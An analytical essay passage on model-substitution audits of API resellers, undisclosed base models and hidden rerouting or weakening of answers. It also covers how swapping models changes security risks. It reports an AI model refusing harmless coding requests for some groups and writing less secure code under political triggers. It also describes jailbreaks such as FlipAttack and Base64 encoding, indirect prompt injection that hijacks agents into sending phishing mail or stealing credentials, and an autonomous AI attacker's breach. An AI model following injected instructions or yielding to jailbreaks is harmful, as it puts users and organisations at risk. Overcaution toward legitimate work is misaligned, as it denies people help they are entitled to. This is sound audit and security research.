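To measure how often LLMmap makes mistakes, the researchers set up six endpoints. Three served GPT-5, Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner under their real names. The other three used the same names but ran GLM-4-9B, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-Chat. LLMmap wrongly flagged the correctly labeled endpoints 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time.

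At a false positive rate of 3%, 24 endpoints that all ran the advertised model would produce about 0.7 false alarms on average (24 × 0.03). If the errors were independent, the chance of 11 or more false alarms would be less than one in a billion.

But there are good reasons to think that the true false positive rate was higher:

- The honest test endpoints simply served the claimed model. A real reseller might add a system prompt or change the settings, and the earlier tests of relays showed that such changes can make an honest endpoint fail.
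- The check covered only three of the eight models. Five of the 11 mismatches involved models outside it.
- Endpoints from one reseller share software and suppliers, so one harmless quirk could cause several failures at once.

The 5% rate for missed substitutes has a similar problem, because all three substitutes were in the database. LLMmap might miss a larger share of substitutes that aren't in the database.

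In its developers' more varied tests, LLMmap identified models added after training with 81.3% accuracy. At that accuracy, about 4.5 of the 24 would fail on average even if every reseller were honest. The 11 failures are still well above that, though getting that many by chance would no longer be astronomically unlikely.

Model Equality Testing, the two-sample test described earlier, provides better support. The researchers ran it on answers to AIME and GPQA. Of the 11 endpoints that failed the fingerprint check, nine differed significantly from the official endpoint on both sets of questions, and the other two differed on one. Of the 13 that passed, only one differed on both. The two methods mostly agreed, which would be unlikely if the fingerprint failures were random errors.

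This test can't rule out innocent causes either. For GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, the researchers couldn't set a temperature on the official endpoint, while the resellers accepted a temperature of zero. If a reseller applied that setting, its answers would vary less than the official ones, even if it ran the right model.

### The right fingerprint and the wrong answers

Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, yet it produced the worst accuracy results in the study. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, the official endpoint scored 83.8% and the resellers averaged 37.0%, about 47 points lower. On a legal reasoning task, the resellers scored 40 to 43 points below the official endpoint.

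Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real model but turned off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. This would probably leave the wording of short answers intact. But it doesn't fully explain the size of the drop, because the official DeepSeek-Chat scored 73% on the same MedQA questions without reasoning before it answered.

The three resellers' scores were also suspiciously close, between 36.6% and 37.3%. They may all have bought access from the same supplier, or their software may have cut answers short. For example, a limit on output length could stop the model before it named an option. Checking the raw answers would help to settle this, because they would show whether the answers stopped halfway or were confident but wrong.

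Gemini-2.5-flash also accounts for most of the average losses on the medical and legal questions. The paper's counts of right and wrong answers make it possible to recalculate the averages without it:

| Reseller | Average loss, three models | Average loss without Gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17.0 points | 3.2 points |
| E | 15.7 points | 1.3 points |
| H | 14.8 points | 0.3 points |

GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-Chat bought from E or H nearly matched the official accuracy on these questions. But A's DeepSeek-Chat scored 10 points below the official accuracy on the legal task.

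On the maths and science questions, which covered all eight models, the average losses were 9.8 points for A, 6.5 for H and 2.6 for E. The largest losses were on AIME, where A's Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points below the official endpoint and its DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 39 points below. A's Gemini-2.5-pro endpoint had passed the fingerprint check, with the same distance as the official endpoint.

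The researchers found no relationship between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy, but with 24 endpoints from three resellers, they could easily have missed a moderate one. E charged about five times the official price for DeepSeek-Chat, yet its answers differed significantly from the official ones.

### Harmful answers

The same resellers could also distort safety research. The researchers disguised 150 harmful requests with four known jailbreaks, sent them to three of the models, and had GPT-4o-mini score how harmful each answer was.

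The clearest difference was again on Gemini-2.5-flash. With FlipAttack, a jailbreak that scrambles the order of the characters in a request, the official endpoint scored 0.90 on one set of requests and the resellers about 0.67. Researchers who used one of these resellers would have concluded that the model was safer than it was. But the resellers' versions may not have been more cautious. A model has to unscramble the request before it can comply, so a fault that makes it less accurate could also make it less useful to an attacker.

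Some differences went the other way. When requests to GPT-5-mini were encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, A scored 0.04 and the official endpoint 0.02. I wouldn't read much into this difference, because both scores are close to zero and the set contained only 100 requests. DeepSeek-Chat showed smaller differences, in both directions.

### Three resellers in a large market

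The 46% failure rate covers only three resellers, with five failures out of eight at A, two out of eight at E and four out of eight at H, so replacing one reseller could have changed it a lot. The researchers chose these three partly for their popularity with academics, and they decline to extend the results to the other 14. They also tested during a single period, and a reseller can change suppliers at any time.

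The study identified 17 services but tested the models of only three. Some later accounts make it sound broader. Qian (2026), a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, writes that the researchers audited 17 services and found widespread swapping.

Qian's own research, published in May 2026, describes how these resellers, known in China as transfer stations, operate. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and the transfer station forwards their requests through its own accounts abroad. Other businesses supply the accounts, foreign phone numbers and real people to pass identity checks. If a developer such as Anthropic closes one account, the transfer station switches to another.

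Customers include students, professors, programmers and companies. They can often buy access to Claude for about a tenth of the official price. Qian describes three sources of income behind these prices, based on public discussions among Chinese developers:

1. The transfer station gets access cheaply and resells it. It may collect free trial credit on many accounts, share one $200 monthly subscription among several customers, or buy accounts that someone opened with stolen cards.
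2. It sends requests to a cheaper model, or charges for more tokens than the customer needed.
3. It keeps the customers' prompts and the model's answers, which it could sell as training data.

It is unclear how widespread the last two are. Qian notes that nobody has verified whether transfer stations systematically sell their records, and customers who complain of "dumbed-down" answers usually can't prove that the model has changed.

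*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) lists ten relays with median discounts of 94% to 98% off official prices. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit. Lenhard writes for Vectoral, a security company. These are advertised prices, so they don't show whether customers received the model they ordered.

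Estimates of the market's size don't show how often services run a different model either. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans*, reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. One business can run many servers, so dividing three resellers by 80,000 servers doesn't give a meaningful rate. Team Cymru saw 17 relays sending data straight to Anthropic's API, which suggests that at least some customers reach a real Claude model, but it couldn't read the requests or the answers.

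The US government is mainly worried about a different use of transfer stations. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of collecting answers from American models on a huge scale, partly through transfer stations, to train their own models. The agencies recommend that American developers subtly alter their models' responses to suspected offenders. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), developers can also send these users to less capable models without telling them.

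This complicates future audits. If a developer mistakes a busy transfer station for a company copying its model, the transfer station's customers could get answers from a weaker model even though the reseller did nothing to cause it. The advisory came out in September 2026, after the shadow API study, so it isn't evidence that developers were already substituting weaker models when the researchers ran their tests.

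### What a reseller gains by substituting

Suppose a reseller buys the named model for c dollars per million tokens and a cheaper substitute for c′. If the substitute answers a share ε of the requests and writes answers of the same length, the reseller saves

ε(c − c′)

for every million tokens it sells. In December 2025, GPT-5 had a list price of $10 per million output tokens, and DeepSeek-Chat cost $0.42. The saving is therefore $9.58 × ε. The three resellers sold GPT-5 output for $7.14 (E), $10.00 (A) and $10.90 (H), which gives these profits per million output tokens if DeepSeek-Chat were the substitute:

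| Share substituted | Reseller's cost | Profit at E's price | Profit at A's price | Profit at H's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10.00 | −$2.86 | $0.00 | $0.90 |
| 10% | $9.04 | −$1.90 | $0.96 | $1.86 |
| 30% | $7.13 | $0.01 | $2.87 | $3.77 |
| 100% | $0.42 | $6.72 | $9.58 | $10.48 |

At H's price, substituting 10% of requests would double the profit, which makes partial substitution attractive to a dishonest seller. At E's price, a reseller paying list prices would have to substitute about 30% of requests to break even. Input tokens matter less because they cost $1.25 per million for GPT-5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek-Chat, so substituting 10% of requests saves about 10 cents per million.

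These examples illustrate the incentive, but the study didn't find DeepSeek-Chat behind any of the GPT-5 endpoints. A low price doesn't prove substitution, because many resellers don't pay list prices. If a transfer station gets GPT-5 at a tenth of the list price, a million output tokens cost it $1.00, and replacing all of them with DeepSeek-Chat saves only $0.58. If it uses accounts bought with stolen cards, the real model may cost it almost nothing, and paying for a substitute would reduce its profit.

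Paying for a substitute model seems even less sensible at the largest discounts. At 97.8% off, GPT-5 output would sell for $0.22 per million tokens, about half of DeepSeek-Chat's list price. A reseller charging that little needs very cheap access to some model, or another source of income such as selling records. It might still substitute a model rather than return an error when its accounts run out of quota or the developer closes them. If so, substitution would be most common at busy times and after a wave of account closures.

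Resellers can also make money from the number of tokens. Many developers charge less for text they have recently processed for the same account, such as a long document that a customer asks several questions about. Qian points out that a transfer station that keeps switching accounts loses this discount, so customers use up more of their credit on the same work, even if they get the model they ordered.

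### Documented hosts have faults too

In a 2024 survey by Gao and colleagues, 11 of 31 endpoints from known companies (35%) also differed from their reference models. This rate is not directly comparable with the 46% for shadow APIs, because an endpoint could fail the 2024 test after a small change in precision or sampling, but failed the fingerprint check only if its answers looked more like another model's.

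Applying the same kind of test to both groups gives a slightly better comparison. Of the 24 shadow endpoints, 16 differed significantly from the official ones on GPQA and 11 did on AIME. These rates are at least as high as the rate among documented hosts, but the prompts, models and sample sizes were all different, so the comparison is only rough.

Documented hosts fairly often have faults unrelated to model substitution. *API-TAIL* classified 36 endpoints for two open-weight models and set ten aside as unusual because they served 4-bit copies, added their own system prompts according to their documentation, or ignored the temperature that the customer requested. The study assumed that the other 26 were honest, so it can't show how many hosts secretly substitute models.

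When a documented host of an open-weight model fails a test, an auditor can try other settings on their own copy and ask the company what it changed. If an anonymous reseller of GPT-5 gives a suspicious result, the auditor can't run their own copy because the weights aren't public, and there is often no company to contact.

Developers are well placed to check how other companies host their models, because they know how the models should behave and a badly run copy could damage their reputation. But a developer's own endpoint can be a misleading reference if it applies unusual settings, such as the penalty on repeated words mentioned earlier. Developers could make the checks fairer by publishing the settings they expect hosts to use. Since they often compete with those hosts for customers, it would also help if outsiders could repeat the checks.

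Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, and independent websites offer automated tests. A badge is only the reseller's claim unless a customer can repeat the test. The independent sites may eventually collect results from far more than three resellers, but they would still need a representative sample to estimate a market-wide rate, and people are more likely to test a service they already distrust.

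## Why do companies leave the model unnamed or change it without notice?

A reseller that swaps in a cheaper model has an obvious reason to keep quiet about it. Better-known companies also leave customers unsure which model answered, and sometimes they defend doing so. There are three ways this happens:

- Unnamed base: the company sells a model under its own name without saying whose model it started from.
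- Unmarked routing: the company announces that it sends some requests to another model, but doesn't mark the answers that come from it.
- Unannounced change: the company replaces the model, or changes how it runs, and tells nobody.

If a company doesn't name the base model that its own model was built from, the product may still run the model on its label, and the customer lacks only that model's history. With unmarked routing, the customer knows that some answers come from another model, but not which ones. If the company changes the model without notice, the customer has no reason to ask whether it changed.

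### Cursor's unnamed base model

On 19 March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, released its own coding model, Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credits the improvement over earlier versions to the company's first round of continued pretraining, which means training an existing model on more text, in this case mostly code. This implies that Composer 2 started from another model, but the post didn't name it.

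According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts as Fynn found the answer within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy on a local machine and read this identifier in an outgoing request:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere is Cursor's corporate name, and "kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The rest is guesswork, but "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning and "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery.

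Fynn relied on leaked metadata and didn't need to study any of the model's answers. Behavioural fingerprinting would have been much slower. Only Cursor served Composer 2, so there was no independent copy to compare it with. LLMPrint, which tests whether one model descends from another, might have worked, but it takes thousands of requests, and someone would first have had to suspect that Kimi was the base model.

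The leak was also partly luck. Fynn noted that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The identifier was only a label, and Cursor could have chosen one that didn't mention Kimi. Confirmation from both companies settled the matter.

Cursor had a reasonable defence on two points. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest was Cursor's own training. Moonshot said that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger nevertheless called not naming the base model "a miss" and promised to name the next model's base.

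Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published a week after the launch, describes how the company chose its base model. It compared candidates on their ability to predict Cursor's own code, programming knowledge, ability to track a program's state, and efficiency. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

The share of computing measures how much work Cursor added to Composer 2, but it doesn't show how much of Kimi's behaviour survived. Fingerprinting studies have found that heavily retrained models often remain recognisable. The partnership better addresses whether Cursor had permission to use Kimi, although VentureBeat suggested that the launch may not have met the attribution requirements in Kimi's licence.

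Cursor's public apology didn't explain why it had left out Kimi's name. VentureBeat points to the company's $29.3 billion valuation, which rested partly on its image as a research lab, and to customers' sensitivity about Chinese suppliers. According to The Decoder, naming Kimi would have meant admitting that Cursor couldn't build a frontier model of its own. Both explanations are plausible, but they are journalists' inferences.

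Cursor kept its promise with the next version. Cursor's *Composer 2.5 is now live!* lists "Built on Kimi K2.5" among the model's features, and Cursor's product page adds that 85% of the computing went into additional training. But Cursor didn't disclose its additional training data or the model that generated its synthetic practice tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

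### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Developers also switch models when a request looks dangerous. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors look for suspicious cybersecurity activity and send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that the monitors may also affect legitimate security work.

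At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line program displayed a notice when OpenAI rerouted a request. OpenAI said that its other programs would follow within days, and that API request logs would name the model that answered. So for a short time, many users could read on a public page that OpenAI might reroute their requests, but saw no notice when it did.

OpenAI initially applied many of these checks to whole accounts, so a security researcher could presumably lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex for unrelated work too. To regain access, they had to join a programme that verified their identity. Without a notice, they might have blamed the weaker answers on their own prompts and never applied.

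OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.6. If a request needs an additional safety check, Codex displays a message that the answer will take longer. The user can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. OpenAI promises that Codex won't silently switch models "through this control", which doesn't rule out silent switches by other means.

When companies use OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models through the API, a suspicious request returns an error instead of another model's answer. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a company can also lose access temporarily after repeated suspicious requests. If the company hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, one user's behaviour can cause all of them to lose access. This is harsher than rerouting, but an auditor can't mistake an error for an answer from the named model.

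Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, relies on visible fallback. Classifiers check each request, and if they block one, a less capable Claude Opus model may answer instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists the topics that trigger this:

- offensive cybersecurity
- much of biology that could have both helpful and harmful uses
- attempts to copy the model through distillation
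- a narrow set of tasks in frontier AI development

In Claude's own apps, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers also scan files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch.

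On the API, by contrast, a company that builds on Fable 5 gets a refusal unless it has named another model as a fallback to answer instead. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (a June 2026 guide for developers), the response names the model that produced the final answer, and a separate list shows every model that was tried, with the tokens each one used.

A careless developer can still log the wrong model. When an application streams an answer, the API's first message contains the name of the model the developer requested. If a classifier stops Fable 5 halfway through and Opus finishes the answer, Opus's name appears only later in the stream. After a fallback, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to Opus for about an hour. Those responses lack the usual switch marker because no model refused, so the developer has to check the model name.

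The application's users see none of this unless the developer passes it on. A shopper who asks a Fable-based chatbot about a cleaning chemical might get an unlabeled answer from Opus, even though Anthropic had told the chatbot's developer about the switch.

Evaluators also need a record of which model produced each answer. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on tasks that trigger its classifiers, so a benchmark score for Fable 5 could partly measure a different model. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), keeps this record. Its automatic fallback works only through Anthropic's own API, not through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

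### Weakened answers with no notice

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it treated frontier AI development differently from the other restricted topics. Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier AI development, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful, and this would "not be visible to the user", according to the original system card passage reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

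According to the passage, Anthropic could weaken answers by rewriting the prompt, using steering vectors (which push a model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or adding a small set of specially trained parameters. None of these methods replaces the model, so a customer who checked the model name in the response would have found the correct name, "Fable 5", even if Anthropic had deliberately weakened the answer.

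Anthropic estimated that the change would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An auditor who sampled ordinary traffic at random would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including even one affected request, and would then have to recognise that the response was weaker than it should have been. Only someone who tested the restricted topics would have had much chance of finding the change, and customers knew to look only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

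Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5 quickly drew criticism from open-source researchers, policy experts and former Anthropic employees, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Some objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a research group, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same kind of research. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said that Anthropic was taking away his access in an underhand way. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* adds that critics feared academics could no longer benchmark the model.

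Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised. According to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find ways around it, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model sooner while wrongly affecting very few requests. Under the new rule, flagged requests visibly fell back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the change on 11 June.

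This is the best argument for silence in any of these cases, because it gives a reason for hiding the safeguard as well as for having one. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives after the change. But a hidden false positive does more harm than a visible one. An engineer who gets a notice can rephrase the request, complain or use another model, while one who doesn't know the answer was weakened may build on it, or abandon a good idea because it seemed not to work. Anthropic would also hear about fewer of its mistakes.

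The drawback of being open may also have been temporary. By September 2026, Anthropic said frontier AI development was among the topics with its lowest false positive rates, although it didn't publish the rates in that article.

### Names that point to a new model

A customer can also get a different model because the developer has assigned the same name to a new release. Developers often offer both a fixed version name, which refers to one release, and an alias, which refers to whichever release they currently recommend. With an alias, customers don't have to change their software for each new release, and the developer can retire old models with less disruption. OpenAI warns users of its cybersecurity programme that the model an alias refers to can change and depends on which models the customer has permission to use. An auditor and a customer could therefore request the same name on the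 same day and get different models.

Suppose a developer offers an invented alias, Alder-latest. In March it refers to Alder 2.0, and an auditor saves reference answers from it. In April the developer moves the alias to Alder 2.1. In May the auditor tests a relay that sells Alder-latest, using a test good enough to tell the releases apart:

| What the relay serves in May | Compared with answers saved in March | Compared with new answers from the developer |
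|---|---|---|
| Alder 2.1 | Fails | Passes |
| Alder 2.0 | Passes | Fails |

Using the saved answers, the auditor flags the relay that switched to the developer's new model and clears the one still serving the old model. Collecting new answers from the developer fixes this, but a pass then shows only that the relay matches the developer's current model. If the customer approved Alder-latest in March after testing it on their own work, a pass in May doesn't show that the relay still serves the model they approved. An audit of an alias is no longer valid once the developer points the alias to a different model, and the customer may not know when that happens. With a fixed name, the saved answers remain a usable reference for longer.

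The safeguards around a model can change while its name stays the same. Fable 5 kept its name in June when Anthropic replaced hidden weakening with a visible fallback to another model. On 6 August, Anthropic updated the biology classifier in its own apps and API, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow, so for a while requests to the same model could be handled differently depending on the cloud. Anthropic also switched the model that answers blocked biology questions from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

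One model can also have two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that they have identical weights. They have different names because Mythos 5.1, which is available only to vetted customers, has looser safeguards. A fingerprint that depended only on the weights couldn't tell them apart, although the difference in safeguards could lead to different responses to a biology question.

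Changes to the harness are even easier to miss. Goldman recalls developers' complaints earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, in ways that made it perform worse. A customer who noticed the drop might well have suspected that Anthropic had switched models.

### Reasons to change and reasons to stay silent

Companies have good reasons to change models. When a service is busy, answering with a second model may be better than returning an error. An old release takes up hardware that a newer one could use. A specialised model can be much cheaper. Composer 2, for example, was a tenth of the price per token that The Decoder lists for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that believes its model could help someone write malware should probably not let it answer every request.

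Load, cost, retirement and most safety measures give companies a reason to change the model, but not to hide the change. A company that reroutes a request already knows which model it chose, so it can easily add the name to the answer. A company that would rather not substitute models can follow the example of Anthropic's API, which returns overload errors to the customer and uses a fallback only after a safety refusal.

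Companies' remaining reasons for silence are avoiding commercial embarrassment, protecting trade secrets and keeping people from probing a safeguard. Only the last benefits anyone besides the company, and a company could disclose that an answer came from another model without revealing exactly what triggered the switch. Customers would soon ignore notices about every small software update, so a sensible rule might be to notify them whenever a change could alter a decision they have already made, such as approving a supplier or publishing a benchmark score.

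Customers want notice for different reasons, depending on how they use the answers. Researchers need to know which model produced a result so that others can repeat it. Companies with rules about foreign suppliers need to know where a base model came from. Customers may also pay more when a change is hidden. Anthropic charges the Opus rate for an answer that visibly falls back to an Opus model, whereas a secretly weakened answer from Fable 5 would presumably have cost the full Fable price.

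### Could an audit look like copying?

In their September 2026 advisory on copying, the NSA, CISA and FBI in effect recommended a hidden change, in which suspected copiers would get subtly altered answers. Under Anthropic's published rule for Fable 5, a suspected distillation attempt instead leads to a visible refusal or fallback.

An auditor could resemble the people the agencies want to stop. In the advisory, the agencies tell companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, unusually heavy use of a subscription and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also say that the accused companies spread their requests over many providers and check answer quality to detect countermeasures. An auditor may open a new account to avoid recognition, send the same prompts to several providers in a burst and look for signs that the answers have got worse. These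 similarities suggest that developers might confuse the two, though the agencies do not report this.

The risk is probably low for a single small audit. The five-question test by Miao and colleagues takes 250 requests to a relay and 5,000 to the official endpoint for the reference answers, and the answers are too short to be of much use for training a model. The activity the agencies describe involves billions of tokens over millions of requests. But a website that ran the 250-request test on 100 relays every week would send 1.3 million requests a year, many of which might reach the same developer. Audits that collect long, reasoned answers would look more suspicious.

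If a developer did alter its answers to an auditor, an honest relay could fail the test, whether the developer altered the reference answers or those sent through the relay.

An auditor can reduce this risk by telling the developer about the reference requests while keeping the test of the relay secret. That doesn't work when the developer's own service is under audit, because the developer could single out the auditor's requests.

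## What security risks change when the model changes?

Suppose a company reviews the security of an AI assistant that reads employees' email, writes code and runs commands. The reviewers hide malicious instructions in test emails, ask for things the assistant should refuse, check its code for flaws and record its network connections. The assistant passes. A few months later, the assistant runs on a different model because the supplier has pointed an alias at a new release or started sending some requests to a cheaper model.

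Part of the review still holds, because the assistant has the same permissions as before and the company's firewall blocks the same addresses. But the reviewers measured how the old model behaved, and the new one may behave quite differently. Many published comparisons are between Chinese and American models, because US agencies and security companies are particularly interested in them.

### Malicious instructions in documents

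An agent that reads email or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also calls it agent hijacking. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

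According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login credentials.

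The announcement gives the ratio but not the underlying rates. A ratio of 12 could mean 1% against 12% or 5% against 60%, and a company would probably respond to those very differently. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran model weights locally instead of using the vendors' APIs, so the DeepSeek results describe the models, not DeepSeek's own service. The weights of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 aren't public, so CAISI presumably tested those two through a hosted service, which may add safeguards.

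CAISI isn't a disinterested party, although it doesn't sell a competing model. It did the evaluation in response to a presidential plan that directs it to study Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the announcement to say that "American AI dominates". The models tested are also more than a year old.

The gap between two American models can be just as large. In the injection competition described earlier, attempts succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5.

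Rerunning the old attacks on the new model is a good start, but it can miss weaknesses that only the new model has. NIST concluded from experiments on agent hijacking that evaluations need to be adaptive, because red teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system) can reveal new weaknesses even in a system that resists known attacks.

### When only some requests go to the substitute

If the reviewed model follows malicious instructions in a share a of tests, the substitute does so in a share b, and the substitute answers a share ε of requests, the expected rate is

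r = (1 − ε)a + εb

Suppose the reviewed model fails 1% of the tests and the substitute fails 12%. These rates are invented, though their ratio matches CAISI's. If 20% of requests go to the substitute, the expected rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 12% = 3.2%

Out of 1,000 malicious emails, the assistant would follow about 32 instead of 10. The substitute would account for 24 of the 32, although it handled only a fifth of the emails. An attacker can also try more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 emails succeeds rises quickly with the share substituted:

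| Share of requests substituted | Expected failure rate | Chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 39% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 65% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 80% |
| 100% | 12.0% | Over 99% |

A small repeat of the review could easily miss this increase. With 100 test emails, the reviewers should expect about three failures instead of one, but the original model would produce three or more by chance about 8% of the time.

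The calculation also assumes that requests go to the substitute at random. A supplier trying to save money might send it the longest requests, which often have documents attached. If every request containing an outside document went to the substitute, the failure rate on malicious documents would be 12%, even if those requests made up only a fifth of the traffic.

### Refusals

A company with a public chatbot relies partly on the model to refuse dangerous requests. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A chatbot that passed its review with an American model could fail badly with R1-0528, unless the company had its own filter to check requests before they reached the model.

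A new model can also refuse harmless requests. CrowdStrike, an American security company, asked DeepSeek-R1 to write ordinary code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote the code. In some of the refusals, DeepSeek-R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then answered with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike had run the downloaded weights with no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

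Safety refusals can leave a customer less secure. In July 2026 an autonomous AI attacker broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached what Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes as a limited set of internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with frontier models on commercial APIs, but the details it uploaded triggered their safety guardrails, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. A security team whose assistant switches to a stricter model could lose the assistant's help during an incident.

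### Generated code

Changing the model can make generated code less secure without causing any visible error. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of 50 coding tasks in which researchers kept each task the same and added phrases to the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They used 121 combinations of phrases and repeated every prompt five times, so each model received 30,250 prompts.

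Another language model then scored how vulnerable each program was. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

CrowdStrike presents this as roughly the largest effect it found, so the typical effect is probably smaller. Each combination of phrases had only 250 responses, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to be an overestimate. The scoring model was 91% accurate on 85 programs that a person had checked. If it made mistakes equally often with and without the added phrases, its mistakes would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

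In a more elaborate test, DeepSeek-R1 built a working web application for a Uyghur group, but the application did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less severe. CrowdStrike tentatively suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association also affected the code it wrote. The company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

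Without the political phrases, DeepSeek's code was about as secure as that of Western open-weight models, according to Lawfare's account of the study. In CrowdStrike's baseline results, reasoning models generally wrote more secure code than non-reasoning models of the same size, and newer models did better than older ones. A supplier that swaps in an older model could therefore make a coding assistant's code less secure even when prompts contain no political phrases.

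Booz Allen, an American technology company that works on defence and national security, ran a similar test in May 2026. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt said that the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder's code rose by 130%. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose by at most 20%, Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

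According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, these percentages are based on only 1,016 of the study's 3,389 runs, because refusals left the researchers unable to score the others for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 prompt variations, that would be seven or eight programs per combination. The refusals could also bias the comparison, because the programs a model agrees to write for one customer may not be comparable with those it writes for another.

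The appendix also overstates the refusals. It says that the Chinese models refused "in all cases" to help US agencies with projects directed at China, while accepting matching projects directed at Russia. But the chart of average refusal rates for the China-related tasks shows no model above 80%.

Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately, but it still calls for a ban on the Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. It also promotes its own tools for testing models. Its data don't support a simple rule based on nationality. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. This test gives Cursor's customers little reason to object to Composer 2 being built on Kimi K2.5, though they may have had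 other reasons when they learned of it.

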